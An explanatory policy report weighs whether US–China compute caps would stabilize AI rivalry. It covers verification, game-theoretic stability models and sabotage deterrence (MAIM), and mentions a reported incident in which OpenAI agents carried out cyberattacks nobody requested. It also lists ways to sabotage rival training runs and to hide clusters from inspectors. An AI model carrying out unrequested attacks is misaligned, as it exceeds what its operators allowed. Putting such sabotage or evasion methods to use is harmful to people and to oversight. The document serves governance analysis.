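# Do international compute caps stabilize or destabilize great-power AI rivalry?

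## What compute caps are and which ones have been proposed

An international compute cap is an agreement between states to limit the computing power that governments and companies may use to develop artificial intelligence. Most proposals begin with the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. They come from people who fear that AI systems will soon become too capable for anyone to control. No cap is in force. Researchers, officials and company leaders disagree about whether one would ease or intensify the rivalry between the two countries, and they borrow much of their vocabulary from nuclear arms control.

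Compute is the field's word for the computing power that goes into developing or running AI. Specialized chips in data centers supply most of it. Developers spend it on training, in which the chips adjust billions or trillions of numerical settings until a model performs well, and on inference, the running of the finished model for its users. They count the size of a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and the total is a matter of multiplication:

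$$\text{total FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{operations per second per chip} \times \text{seconds}$$

An H100, the Nvidia data-center chip often used as a unit for measuring compute, performs roughly $10^{15}$ useful operations a second when training at low precision. A thousand of them would pass $10^{24}$ FLOP in about twelve days, and sixteen would take two years. A developer can therefore trade chips against time, up to a point, so a limit on one increases the need for the other.

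### Why limits fall on compute

AI also advances through better algorithms, better data and skilled researchers, but these are hard for a treaty to limit, partly because an algorithm can be sent by email. Chips have to be manufactured, shipped and installed, and very few firms can make the advanced ones: Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan does most of the manufacturing, and the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines needed to make them. The data centers that house the chips are large and use a lot of power.

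In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base their case for verification on the fact that frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, so inspectors who can find the chips can find the development. They also warn that the longer states wait, the more likely hardware is to spread and the supply chain to loosen, which could erode this advantage.

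Compute is a much less satisfactory measure of danger. Governments fear what a system can do, and nobody knows which scale of training produces which dangerous ability. The relation also changes from year to year, because better algorithms and data let developers get more from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about $5 \times 10^{24}$. Both were near the frontier when they were released, but later models trained with that much compute will probably be more capable, perhaps much more. Even these figures are estimates, since many developers do not publish how much compute they used. A count of training FLOP also leaves out inference, although models can often solve harder problems when given more computing time.

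### What a cap can limit

A cap on individual training runs limits how many operations may be used to train one model. Countries can still own as many chips as they like, which makes the cap easy to accept. Compliance is hard to verify because inspectors have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. A government that fully complies could still keep enough hardware to exceed the cap at short notice.

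Some caps limit the hardware itself, either the stock of chips or the capacity of a site. Counting hardware is easier than monitoring its use, and a party that wants to cheat must first obtain the chips. But these caps are blunt, because a chip used to serve customers counts the same as one used to train the next model. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on a personal blog, offers a simple version in which the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of additional data centers each may build. The post calls this agreement coarse but argues that it would still cause a considerable delay, because self-improving AI depends on massive additions of capacity.

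Under some proposals, the parties agree that nobody will build a system with a particular capability, such as carrying out AI research without human help, and they use compute limits to enforce the agreement. They can change the FLOP limit as algorithms improve. But they need an agreed way to measure how close a system is to the prohibited capability, and tests are clearest after the system has already been trained. The two proposals used as examples in the rest of this report both use compute limits to restrict capability, though they would produce very different worlds.

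### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Their draft, which MIRI published in November 2025, would prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The halt would come well short of superintelligence, before any system could automate AI research, because AI might become far superhuman within months or a few years of that point.

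The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, which would govern the agreement and could admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI. Because it is small, the council could change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and their verification. Other countries would join for security and for access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and those that refused would face sanctions. Scher and colleagues regard global reach as essential. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two powers without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

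The draft prohibits training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP, though the parties could revise both thresholds. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing chips, the coalition would track new ones from the factory, and any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The hardware limit backs up the training limit because, by the arithmetic above, a hidden cluster of sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the prohibited scale. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored facilities. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would take over some of the work of distinguishing training from inference, if engineers can build them.

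The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise increase capabilities under any fixed limit on FLOP. The coalition would prohibit work that advances toward superintelligence or endangers verification, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. The draft also provides for coercing states that refuse, with measures ranging from export controls and visa bans to disrupting a superintelligence project if necessary.

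Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme has drawbacks, which include losing beneficial AI, giving up the American lead and risking leaks of sensitive information through inspections. They also say that the political will is missing. They judged the scheme technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately, but said that advances in AI could weaken it. They made that judgment a year ago, and AI has since begun to speed up its own development.

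### Plan A

The other running example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which appeared in July 2026. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and it published a 2025 report predicting dire outcomes from AI (Axios, *First look*, 2026). *Plan A* is written as a scenario, but it is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but Washington and Beijing strike a deal in 2029 that delays it until 2040.

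The deal targets the intelligence explosion, very rapid progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. The two governments would set a ceiling on AI development and adjust it over time so that AI keeps improving at roughly its historical pace, then pause development from 2035 to 2040. Semafor described the whole plan as a temporary pause, though that fits the last five years better than the earlier ones. Monitors would watch the data centers that train frontier models, whose operators would also have to publish their architectures, training methods and techniques for keeping models under control. Data centers that only serve customers would stay private. Several companies in several countries would reach comparable levels, so that no single project builds an overwhelming lead. If the deal collapsed, the compute that the parties had added under it would be destroyed.

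Plan A differs most from MIRI's draft on research. MIRI's draft would suppress knowledge of how to build stronger systems, while Plan A would spread it, on the theory that open methods improve safety work and make enforcement easier. MIRI's draft would also stop new training above an upper threshold set below the scale of models that companies had already released, whereas Plan A would allow supervised growth for years.

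How such a deal would begin is less settled. Rodriguez and Cox, in a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, place the decision to seek it with an American president in 2028 or 2029. Their summary also lists smaller interim steps, such as requiring companies to devote 80 percent of their compute to customers and 20 percent to research and development. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to do the same. He reasons that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States would also slow China.

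### Open racing and the position in December 2026

The alternative to a cap is open racing, in which rivals develop AI with no agreed limit on compute or capability. Under open racing, a government may still regulate its own companies, companies may make promises, and the United States may withhold chips from China through export controls. As of December 2026, the United States and China have not accepted a shared limit, though there was more talk of restraint in 2026 than in any previous year.

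In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" that asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that they turned to government because no company could risk slowing down alone.

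On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee; companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress; and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking into account how hard verification is. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training.

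Amodei described several levels of international agreement, which *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists in order of difficulty. The easiest would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Common testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. The hardest would be a substantial limit on the overall rate of development, or even a pause. Amodei compared the speed limit to treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side its deterrent. These proposals limit use and pace, and a compute cap would be one way to enforce the more demanding ones.

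Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay. Hassabis added that the details needed working through. Altman later wrote that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Berkowitz noted that nothing similar was happening in China, and the former Trump official David Sacks was among those who pointed to the objection that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up. Amodei concedes part of this in his essay, writing that if the democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that don't slow down will pull ahead.

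Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington less than two weeks later. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) had reported that experts expected no slowdown deal, and the two leaders did not reach one. They did agree to establish a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reported that analysts thought the channel might matter longer than the trade results. Such a channel helps two governments talk after something has gone wrong, but it does not limit either one's compute.

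The companies have since moved toward domestic law and voluntary steps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He proposes American legislation that includes speed limits on self-improvement, and wants safety talks with China while the United States maintains its export controls. At the end of that month, Anthropic adopted a small speed limit of its own. According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and the wait could grow over time.

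### The two claims

Large training runs need thousands of chips in buildings that others can find. Supporters of caps argue that a state that accepts a cap and admits inspectors can therefore hardly make a major advance without leaving traces. Each government then knows roughly how far the other has got, and has some warning and a chance to respond if the other attempts a breakout, which means exceeding the limit to gain a lead before anyone can react. Supporters say that neither side then has to build merely because the other might be building, or act in a crisis for fear that it has already lost.

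Critics answer that a cap creates sources of conflict that open racing does not. The parties can quarrel over the limit, and each has reason to suspect cheating whenever it sees an unexplained building or surge in electricity use. Chips and techniques accumulate while the cap holds, so a party that leaves could advance faster than it ever did under open racing, and each party knows this about the other. A government that expects the cap to fail therefore has reason to break out first, or to attack its rival's data centers before the rival can use them.

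## Three meanings of stability

Supporters and critics of a cap can both be right about whether it would stabilize the rivalry, because they use "stability" to mean three different things.

Arms-race stability means that neither side feels pressed to expand its capability in case the other does. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by acting first when a confrontation looks likely. Rivals can have either without an agreement. Durability is an agreement's ability to survive shocks, new technology and changes of government.

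### How they come apart

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) uses simple arithmetic to explain how an arms limit can make a first strike easier. He supposes that a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack to threaten serious retaliation, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If both sides have 800, an attacker must fire about 2,400 to bring the other below 100, three times what it owns. With 400 each it needs about 800, and with 200 each about 200. By the same reasoning, with 150 each it would need only about 100. A treaty that fixed both sides at 150, with perfect inspection, would end the race but leave each side able to disarm the other by striking first. Schelling thought the example too simple to be a strong argument for arms races, but it does show that lower limits are not always safer.

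*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes the reverse situation at sea before the First World War. Britain and Germany raced to build warships, so there was no arms-race stability. But everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal forts protected a fleet in port, and when war came each navy prepared to defend itself. The armies, by contrast, believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization, so they rushed to attack.

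Crisis stability does not guarantee durability either. Under a well-inspected cap, each government might be confident that it could respond to a breakout in time, and so have no reason to act first in a crisis. A newly elected leader could still end the agreement, since leaders, as Jervis points out, cannot bind their successors. Conversely, an agreement might last for decades only because no serious crisis occurred.

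An agreement can also provide arms-race stability without being durable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies agreements that rely on chips able to prove how their owners use them. If the chips report violations but don't block them, the parties keep a lot of compute that they could immediately redirect to forbidden work. Neither has to build more while the agreement holds, but one violation could make it collapse suddenly. The agreement would be hard to repair because finding one secret data center raises suspicion of others, though the violator could offer more intrusive inspections for a while. Conversely, a cap on training runs could outlast several governments while both countries bought chips as fast as they could.

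### Fear of the other side's fear

Crisis stability can fail even when nobody wants a fight. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) gives the example of a man who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. It seems that a small temptation to shoot first could grow with each further guess about what the other is thinking.

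Schelling asked whether this could happen to people who calculate coolly. He gave peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and simultaneous attack 0. He then added a known probability that each side attacks when it shouldn't, through error or irrationality. If that probability is 0.2 for both, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. If it is 0.8, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. With these payoffs, both sides switch to attacking when the probability passes 0.5. Fears about the other side's fears add no further reason to attack, because both sides can see whether the original danger is large enough to justify it.

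The spiral comes back when warning is unreliable. A warning system can miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one, and making one error rarer makes the other more common. A government that feels more threatened will usually act on weaker evidence. That raises the chance that it attacks on a false alarm, which gives its rival a reason to lower its own standard of evidence too. An agreement to require stronger evidence before attacking is hard to enforce, since nobody can observe the standard a government will apply in a future emergency. Schelling suggested that the richer side might even pay for a better warning system for its rival. With AI, the evidence would be chip purchases, electricity use and the movements of researchers, and a large new data center that only serves customers could cause a false alarm.

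Jervis explains why governments become suspicious with the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough for that could also threaten Germany's trade and colonies. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defense and when nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Jervis splits the first condition into two questions. One is whether a dollar spent on defense can offset a dollar spent on offense, which mostly affects arms races. The other is whether it is better to strike or to wait with the forces a state already has, which affects crises.

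Offensive uses of AI are hard to tell from defensive ones. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects several views of the problem. Kreps argues in one chapter that AI progress lies in data, private code and computing clusters, which outsiders find much harder to assess than missiles. A cap with inspections could make some of this visible, but it would not show either government how the other intends to use the AI it is allowed to have.

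### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

Jervis uses two games to analyze when states can cooperate. In the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau, the hunters catch a stag, the outcome they all like best, if everyone stays at their post. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by betraying a partner who cooperates. In the tables below, 4 is a state's best outcome and 1 its worst, and the first number in each cell belongs to state A.

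Stag hunt:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so reassurance doesn't help unless the payoffs change. In the stag hunt, each does best by matching the other, and the problem is trust. Jervis adds that players who expect to meet again indefinitely can treat a prisoner's dilemma much like a stag hunt. This is less reassuring for AI, because a decisive lead in one round could end the game.

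Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence produces a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. They argue that racing then risks war, and that the winner may lose control of the AI or see a few people use it to seize power at home. They conclude that both states should prefer mutual restraint.

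They illustrate this by valuing mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, mutual racing at 1 and restraint alone at 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back whenever it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to exceed one half, so mistrust could still lead the state to race. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it takes the smaller risk and builds.

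Aarne and Petrie put the same question into a formula. They set the value of a working agreement at 1 and that of losing the race at 0. Cheating does not pay as long as

$$U(W) \times (1 - P(\text{doom})) \times P(W \mid D) < 1$$

Here U(W) is the value of winning, P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and P(W | D) is the chance that the first to cheat wins. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, a state needs about a 74 percent chance of winning before cheating pays. If winning is worth 2, it needs only about 56 percent. Above a certain risk of catastrophe, even certain victory is not worth it. That point is 1 − 1/U(W), or one third when winning is worth 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie print it as 1/U(W), which does not follow from their inequality.)

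So governments are in a stag hunt only if they believe that racing is very dangerous, believe that a cheater would probably not win, or care little about dominating each other. A government that is confident it can control its AI and hopes for lasting superiority is in a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to explain why self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. But both governments have to see the danger. If A has prisoner's dilemma payoffs and B has stag hunt payoffs, A races whatever B does, and B, knowing this, races too.

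Aarne and Petrie also concede that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe is unrealistic, since a state would probably rather lose to other humans than to AI. If both governments came to see mutual racing as worse than losing, they would be playing a third game, chicken. Each would try to convince the other that it was going to race anyway, so that the other would give way.

### When to act first

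A simple rule captures much of the dispute about crises. Let q be the probability that the rival is about to gain a decisive lead, L the loss if it does, and k the cost of acting first. If acting would prevent the loss, a state acts when

$$q \times L > k$$

With k = 20 and L = 100, the tipping point is q = 0.2. The state waits at q = 0.15, where the expected loss from waiting is 15, and acts at q = 0.25, where the expected loss is 25. The numbers here and below are illustrative, and nobody has measured these quantities for the United States or China.

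The rule is a simple case of Schelling's own condition, which compares the loss from mistakenly attacking with the loss from mistakenly waiting. Acting when there is no danger loses k, and waiting when there is danger loses L − k more than acting would have. At the tipping point, the odds of danger are k to L − k, here 20 to 80, which is again a probability of 0.2. If acting worked only half the time, the tipping point would double to 0.4.

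"Acting first" can mean breaking out of the cap, sabotaging a data center or launching missiles, and k is different for each. k also depends on what the state gives up by ending the present situation. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, recalls that Japan's leaders chose a disastrous war in 1941 because they were desperate about their strategic position. He also stresses that stability depends more on what leaders believe about the race than on its actual pace, so q is a belief that can be badly wrong.

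A cap can move all three quantities either way:

| | Acting first becomes less attractive if | Acting first becomes more attractive if |
|---|---|---|
| q, the chance of a decisive lead | inspectors can show that large sites are doing permitted work | every unexplained building looks like cheating |
| L, the loss | the two sides stay close enough for the one behind to catch up | stored chips would let a rival get very far ahead before anyone could respond |
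| k, the cost of acting | the state would lose an agreement that it values | inspection records show a saboteur where to strike |

The effects can also work against each other. Suppose inspections lower q from 0.15 to 0.08, but the information they produce makes sabotage much easier and lowers k from 20 to 5. The tipping point then falls to 0.05, which is below q, so the government switches from waiting to acting even though it thinks its rival is less dangerous than before.

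Time matters because a state that can safely wait does not have to decide on suspicion alone. Jervis says that a state that can survive being cheated can in effect choose after its rival has moved. Suppose a government finds an unfamiliar data center and puts q at 0.3. Acting at once means a loss of 20, and doing nothing means an expected loss of 30. If inspectors can settle the matter before a breakout becomes decisive, the government has to act only if the danger is real, which is three times in ten, so its expected loss falls to 6. Inspecting first still has a lower expected loss than acting at once unless more than about 58 percent of breakouts would succeed during the inspection. This ignores the cost of the inspection and the chance that the inspectors are wrong.

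### War and loss of control

The rule covers only what a rival might do, but a state can lose control of its own AI even when its rival poses no threat. Katzke and Futerman treat this risk separately from the risk of war, because a race could start a war before anyone has built superintelligence, and a state that won the race peacefully could still lose control of the superintelligence it built. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a Taiwan Strait crisis more likely to turn into war, though it also calls the effects of advanced AI on international relations very hard to predict.

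A cap that slows development gives safety researchers more time, which should make loss of control less likely. But if the parties enforce it by threatening states that refuse to join, as they would under MIRI's draft as a last resort, it may make war or sabotage more likely. A loose cap could instead calm both governments while companies continue to build systems that nobody knows how to control.

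Reducing the danger of losing control of AI could also give states a reason to cheat. In Aarne and Petrie's model, if winning is worth 1.5, no state has a reason to cheat while the chance of catastrophe is above one third. If safety research reduced that chance to zero, a state that thought it had more than a 67 percent chance of winning would gain by cheating.

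## How stable open racing is

A compute cap has to make the rivalry more stable than the open race it would replace. Rivals in an open race may neglect safety or fight, but they may also restrain each other or stay so evenly matched that none can win outright.

### How rivals trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the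 level of enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

They then look for an equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its safety level alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut raises the chance of disaster by ε. The two effects balance when

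$$\frac{s\,e}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

with a maximum of 1. More rivals and more enmity both mean less safety. Teams are more careful when μ is large, because capability then counts for more than skimping.

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take precautions and weak ones gamble. If all capabilities are public, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

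| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The risk is always lowest when a team knows neither its own position nor its rival's. Compared with knowing only its own position, knowing both raises the risk in the second row and lowers it in the third, because the other quantities differ. With five teams, the chances in the first row become 80, 83 and 83 percent.

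In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. Each state's performance k is again its capability minus its safety level, and

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\exp(m k_i)}{\exp(m k_i) + \exp(m k_j)}$$

The parameter m, called decisiveness, measures how reliably a lead turns into victory. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time at m = 1, 65 percent at m = 6 and 99 percent at m = 50. Higher decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety then adds more to a state's chance of winning. It also changes the effect of openness. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut more corners when they learn they are close. In an example with high enmity, openness is safer than secrecy below m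 = 6 and more dangerous above it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile force without proving it, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built faster instead of giving up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Sputnik, by contrast, was public proof that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because the modelers picked them as illustrations.

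AI companies show signs of the behavior that both models assume. Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that companies once held back new AI models for many months, while by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days or weeks. Better safety procedures explain part of the change, but he blames competition for some of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each said in their published policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did.

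These results are a problem for supporters of caps. A well-inspected cap would let each side see how far along the other is, and equal limits would keep the two close together. The models predict the most corner-cutting under these conditions if a small lead decides the race. A cap would avoid the problem only if it made a sprint so slow or so easy to counter that a small lead no longer won. However, neither model includes a cap, and the disaster in both is an accident that harms everyone, so they don't cover the risk of war.

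The size of the gap also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, that state uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related result by Stafford and others, in which a wider gap lowers the risk if enmity is low but raises it if enmity is high.

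### The Manhattan Trap

War is the first danger in the argument that Katzke and Futerman call the Manhattan Trap, after the American project to build the atomic bomb. The payoffs in their stag hunt rest on five steps:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. To do so it would have to bring a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could match gradual gains, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence.
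2. Governments understand this and care most about survival.
3. A nuclear-armed rival that saw such a project nearing completion would therefore regard it as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centers or chip factories while it still could.
4. A leap sudden enough to give a decisive advantage would also leave very little time to work out how to control the system.
5. Even if control succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over everyone else in their own country. An American victory could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

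Katzke and Futerman consider three ways around the third step. The rival might not realize what superintelligence means, but then it is not racing and the United States does not need to beat it. The United States might hide the project, but its buildings, electricity use and staff would be hard to conceal. Or the rival might hold off because it expects to win, but then the race is too close to leave any time for safety.

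The first step is the weakest, and Katzke and Futerman assume it without defending it. James Fearon disputes it in his chapter of the Kreps collection. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once, using a plan that nobody can test under real conditions. The defender could meanwhile use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon concludes that even a state without advanced AI would remain too dangerous to invade if it could destroy a few of the invader's cities. If he is right, a state has less reason to race and its rival has less reason to attack. Leaders might not believe him, though, and could then still race or attack.

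The third step also needs more support, because attacking a nuclear power itself threatens the attacker's survival. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival might expect a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike not to escalate. But governments have often declined to launch such attacks. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but did not do it.

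The argument is much stronger against a crash program for superintelligence than against a race for general technological advantage, which Katzke and Futerman treat as a separate policy.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) see the same danger but are more hopeful. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that the threat of attack already restrains racers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

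In their view, a rival that builds superintelligence can dominate everyone else if it keeps control of its AI, and endangers everyone if it loses control. States will therefore disable such a project before it is finished. They can spy on a company through a flaw in its phones or office software, bribe or blackmail insiders, or quietly corrupt a training run. If that fails, they can openly hack cooling and power systems, bomb a data center, or threaten something unrelated to AI. Defending a project is much harder than attacking it. Burying a data center would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave it vulnerable to hackers and insiders. A state that expects its rivals to wreck its project has little reason to start, so rivals could reach a stalemate without a treaty.

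*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, says the standoff stays stable only while projects are visible to rivals and easy to sabotage. Both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but that could change. Security also has to keep out terrorists but not a rival's spies. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this condition. They want companies to protect their models from terrorists and disloyal employees, and they think complete protection against a superpower is implausible anyway. They add that the threat of sabotage gives governments leverage to demand inspections, so governments don't have to rely on spying alone.

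The trigger for an attack is also unclear. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research entirely by itself rather than helping human researchers. This line would be hard to see even from inside a company. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had access to extensive internal data at Anthropic this year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If two well-informed organizations can differ over that, a foreign intelligence agency could easily act too early or too late. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments agree in advance on a ladder of responses. Each side would then know what the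 other might do, but still not know which project would provoke it.

The third worry is escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer cyberattacks to bombs, partly because training runs often fail on their own and a well-made attack can pass for an ordinary fault. They also propose putting data centers far from cities. But an attack the victim never detects does not deter it from trying again. If the victim suspects an attack but cannot prove who was responsible, it cannot easily threaten to retaliate, which makes sabotage more tempting. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control as medium in a world of sabotage threats, the reverse in a world like today's, and both as low under an international halt. These ratings are the judgments of a team that favors a halt, but they suggest that sabotage might slow AI down while making war more likely.

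MAIM has shown little sign so far of slowing anyone down. Companies are still openly building enormous data centers, and at least one company has sped up since Hendrycks and colleagues published their paper. Governments may not yet believe that any project is close to superintelligence, or may not take the threat of sabotage seriously. MAIM also needs much of what a treaty needs. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections, understandings not to fortify data centers, and perhaps a joint off-switch. With all of these in place, MAIM would look much like a cap enforced by the threat of sabotage.

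### What games and past arms races show

Nobody has run a race to superintelligence before, but players have simulated one many times in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams play governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. An independent expert questioned the game's three lead facilitators about what they had seen.

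According to the facilitators, players usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. But teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time, so no single team won everything. In nearly all the games, someone stole models or secret techniques. Players sometimes fought earlier, mostly over Taiwan, and disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it. Some players agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, but they had trouble trusting each other and often cheated. The facilitators became more worried that a race would lead to war, and came to think that an agreement to respect each state's autonomy after the race was critical to a good outcome.

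Katzke and Futerman quote the facilitators as saying that the losing side feels justified in attacking because no treaty protects it from what the winner might do next. If a state could make a believable promise about how it would use its lead, that might prevent some of these attacks without limiting compute.

The games are better at showing how a race might go wrong than how likely that is. The designers built the game around a race to extremely powerful AI, players do not face the real consequences of losing, and the evidence comes from three people's memories rather than a count of outcomes. Katzke and Futerman also use the games as part of the evidence for their third step, so the two sources are not fully independent.

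Statistics on real arms races are also mixed. In the summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues, early studies by Lewis Richardson and Michael Wallace found that wars were more common when states were arming quickly. But Horn reported in 1987 that short bursts of rapid arming did not make war more likely. Sample found in 1997 that most arms races were associated with a higher chance of conflict, but that nuclear buildups and races between bitter rivals were not. Because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, these exceptions may fit them better than Sample's general finding.

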